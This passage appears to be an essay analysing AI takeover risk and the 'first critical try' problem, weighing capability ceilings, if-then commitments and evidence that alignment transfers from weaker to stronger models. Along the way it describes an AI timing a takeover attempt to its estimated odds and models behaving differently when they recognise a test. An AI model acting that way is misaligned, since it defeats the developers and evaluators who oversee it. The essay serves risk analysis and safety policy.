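Researchers could try to provoke a failure early to study it, but that may also be dangerous. In one commenter's example, an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by 1 percentage point a day, and the AI will make an attempt when it believes the chance is 23 per cent. If the company convinces it that the chance is 5 points higher than it really is, the AI will try on day 18 instead of day 23. The company finds out about the problem sooner, but it has to accept an 18 per cent risk of takeover.

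### Engineering that works the first time

Carlsmith notes that people sometimes succeed at complex projects on the first try, as with the moon landing, by working on similar problems with lower stakes until they are confident enough to attempt the real one. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* makes the same argument, noting that engineers don't have to build the same bridge 100 times to know it is safe, and that physicists worked out before the first nuclear explosion that it would not ignite the atmosphere.

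A commenter replies that many space probes have failed despite brilliant engineers and large budgets. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) opens with Viking 1, a lander that worked on Mars for six years before its battery seriously deteriorated. Its engineers had foreseen the need for repairs, and NASA could still send it new software from Earth. In 1982 an update intended to help the battery overwrote data that the lander needed to point its antenna, and NASA never regained contact. An AI developer who relies on correcting a model later could have the same problem if a faulty correction prevents further corrections.

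The successes and failures suggest that tests of parts are useful when engineers have a good theory of how the whole will behave. Bridge engineers, for example, know how steel behaves under a full load. The supplement to the book argues, though, that even an excellent theory can fail under new conditions. Newton's laws passed a huge number of tests, but they are inaccurate near the speed of light. Before Einstein, the only hints of this were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A regulator would have needed great courage to forbid a near-light-speed mission on that evidence.

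The engineering examples show how a first critical try could succeed. But AI researchers have no theory of alignment as reliable as Newton's laws, so the examples give little reason to expect success soon.

### What a ceiling can change

*AGI Ruin* distinguishes the difficulty of having to succeed the first time from the difficulty of having little time. Yudkowsky thinks the leading developer will have little time because about five other developers will be able to destroy the world within two years of the leader. He thinks either difficulty would be a terrible threat on its own. A ceiling that every developer obeys could remove much of the time pressure, but developers would still have to succeed the first time if they ever went above the dangerous level.

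While the ceiling stays below that level, nobody has to attempt the first critical try. *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* tentatively suggests building an AI that could take over the world with its creators' help but not by itself. Developers could then use it for research without relying entirely on its motives being good.

But they would be relying on a claim about its abilities. Carlsmith observes that relying on this claim is also a critical try, because people would be in serious danger if it were wrong. If the ceiling is 150 on the invented scale from the previous section and danger really begins at 145, a developer who builds a model at 148 makes a critical try without knowing it. A buffer helps only if the estimate of the dangerous level is roughly right, just as SafeOpt is safe only if harm cannot rise faster than the engineer assumes.

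This is still a useful exchange because developers can usually test abilities more directly than motives. Evaluators can watch a model try to break into a simulated network, but they can't give it a real army to see what it would do. Either kind of test can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently.

What researchers learn below the ceiling must also apply above it. Yudkowsky says they would have to predict all the dangerous problems that will appear later, reproduce them in weaker systems, and find solutions that still work in stronger ones. Suppose there are ten such problems, any of which could be fatal, and researchers have a 95 per cent chance of handling each. If the chances are independent, they have about a 60 per cent chance of handling all ten.

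Extra time could improve those odds. Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, expects researchers to have much better AI tools and more experience with misbehaving models by the time anyone can build superintelligence. He thinks this period offers many opportunities to reduce the risk, which the book he is reviewing largely ignores. A commenter on *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from MIRI, estimates that a three-year window with near-human AI would make takeover about a third as likely, reducing a 30 per cent risk to 10 per cent.

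Nobody can check the estimate, and a commenter on Shlegeris's review doubts that three years would be enough. The commenter says alignment research is still alchemy, and the plan requires it to achieve the equivalent of a moon landing on the first attempt. The value of a ceiling therefore depends partly on how long it lasts, and on whether researchers use the time to understand AI better or mainly to prepare the next jump in capability.

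### Raising the ceiling in ten steps

Suppose developers raise a ceiling ten times, and each step has a 2 per cent chance of irreversible catastrophe if all the earlier steps went well. The chance of surviving all ten is:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82 per cent

If they learn enough from each step to halve the risk of the next, the chance is:

0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × … ≈ 0.96, or 96 per cent

The table adds a less favourable case, in which growing capability raises the risk faster than research reduces it.

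| Risk after a first step of 2% | Risk at the tenth step | Chance of surviving all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Halves each time | 0.004% | 96% |
| Stays the same | 2% | 82% |
| Rises by a quarter each time | 15% | 50% |

The difference between 82 and 96 per cent comes entirely from learning. The favourable case is very demanding, because the risk from a much more capable model has to fall to about 1 in 25,600 by the tenth step. About half of the total risk in this case comes from the first step. If developers waited until they had reduced that first risk to 1 per cent and then halved the risk at each later step, their chance of survival would be about 98 per cent.

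Smaller steps do not reduce the total risk by themselves. If developers divide each step in two and learn nothing extra, they take 20 steps with a risk of about 1 per cent each, and the chance of survival is still 82 per cent. If every step carries a 2 per cent risk regardless of its size, taking 20 steps reduces the chance of survival to 67 per cent.

Smaller steps can make a warning easier to see. Suppose the signs of danger appear only in the last 4 points before the dangerous level. Developers who move 10 points at a time have a 40 per cent chance of testing a model in that range. If they move 2 points at a time, they will test two models there. That helps only if the signs exist, testers recognise them, and the developers stop.

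The risk may also be concentrated in one step. Perhaps the first nine ceilings are all below the dangerous level, and the tenth carries the entire 18 per cent risk because nobody knows whether the alignment methods work on AIs that could take over. Nine successes would make developers more confident without testing the methods on such AIs. Carlsmith notes that the methods might still be adequate, since some dangerous tendencies may not arise by default. But developers who proceeded would still be accepting an 18 per cent risk on the evidence available at the time.

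### Three designs and what each one answers

The weaker form of the objection is that developers will reach the dangerous level before they have learned what weaker models can teach them. The stronger form is that lessons from weaker models may not be good enough, however long developers study those models.

| Design | What happens at the dangerous level | What it answers | What remains unsolved |
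|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling that rises with evidence | Developers reach it later, with better methods | The weaker form | Whether the evidence transfers |
| Permanent ceiling | Nobody reaches it, if the ceiling is low enough and everyone obeys | Both forms | Permanent enforcement and lost benefits |
| If-then commitment without a ceiling | Developers may reach it as soon as their tests and safeguards allow | Neither form, though it helps with known and recoverable dangers | Dangers that tests miss or safeguards cannot contain |

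An if-then commitment is least useful against loss of control, because a company may discover the dangerous ability only after training the model. A very strict commitment could work much like a rising ceiling if it required strong evidence of alignment before training continued.

A permanent ceiling is the only one of the three that answers the stronger form, since it avoids the first critical try. But Yudkowsky argues that even if every major developer holds back, this only delays disaster unless progress in both hardware and software stops. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 1,000 units of computing power today will need only about 4 after five years. Enforcers would have to watch ever more people with ever smaller computers. According to Shlegeris, Yudkowsky and Soares want controls that might cover clusters of as few as eight AI chips, which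 he does not think is a good proposal.

People's view of a rising ceiling depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives 1 to 40 per cent as an example of a high but not extremely high risk of AI takeover. He favours many partial measures, including ways to slow AI development at critical times. For someone with this view, a ceiling that cuts the risk by a third is well worth having. Someone who thinks today's methods will almost certainly fail would want the ceiling to stay where it is until researchers have something much better.

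MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that present work, with help from advanced AI and extra time, will be insufficient, and a critic in the same discussion asks how anyone can be confident that it will be enough. Under a strong version of the precautionary principle, the burden of proof falls on the developers because they want to create the risk. That seems the right rule for a step nobody could reverse, even if MacAskill is right that failure is far from certain.

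A rising ceiling is therefore a better response to the risk of takeover than an if-then commitment alone, if it starts low enough and does not rise automatically. It delays the first critical try and probably makes it safer. But it does not answer the stronger form of the objection, because someone must eventually decide that evidence from below the dangerous level is good enough to justify going above it.

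### What would count as evidence of transfer

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay compares the dispute to a painter wondering whether she will sell enough paintings to pay the rent. Telling her that selling paintings earns money doesn't answer her question. Similarly, almost everyone agrees that developers can learn something from weaker models, but the question is whether they can learn enough.

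In the debate under Barak's post, one critic names two results that would make the defenders' case more plausible. The first is a failure rate close to zero on alignment tests within a model's abilities, so that the model almost never deletes a user's code by mistake, for example, or lies in its written reasoning. The second is a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a small language model from 2019. The critic doubts that either would be enough to change the overall conclusion. Another participant warns against treating a falling failure rate as proof of progress, because companies can train away the failures they see.

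Barak puts more weight on how alignment methods perform as models grow. He does not expect current methods to be adequate for much stronger systems, but thinks researchers can find out which ones improve with scale and which break. A method that worked across many generations, including models from different companies, would support his view, while failures that kept getting worse as models grew would be evidence against raising the ceiling.

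Carlsmith takes a position between the two. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he calls the most fundamental problem "generalization without room for mistakes", because nobody can safely test whether an AI would reject a real chance to take over. But he also thinks imperfect understanding may be tolerable. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he notes that image-recognition systems make mistakes no person would make, yet are often reliable enough on pictures unlike those in their training. AIs with strange motives might be safe enough in the same way. The comparison gives some reason to expect that good behavior will transfer to new situations, but people can correct an image-recognition system after most of its mistakes, while an AI takeover could leave them unable to correct anything.

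Accurate predictions would be better evidence than a good score on familiar tests. Before each rise in the ceiling, developers could state how often the next model will fail in situations they have not used for training, and outside evaluators could check. If the developers predicted 1 failure in 10,000 trials and the evaluators found 40, the ceiling would stay where it was until someone could explain the difference. Adaptive managers test rival models of a fishery in much the same way.

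A long run of correct predictions, especially across large differences in capability, would be a good reason to trust the theory behind them. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that Newton's laws had a better record and still failed outside the range in which people had tested them. One response would be to keep the ceiling in place while any important anomaly remained unexplained. But researchers might need decades to explain one, and they could still miss a problem that produced no anomaly below the dangerous level.
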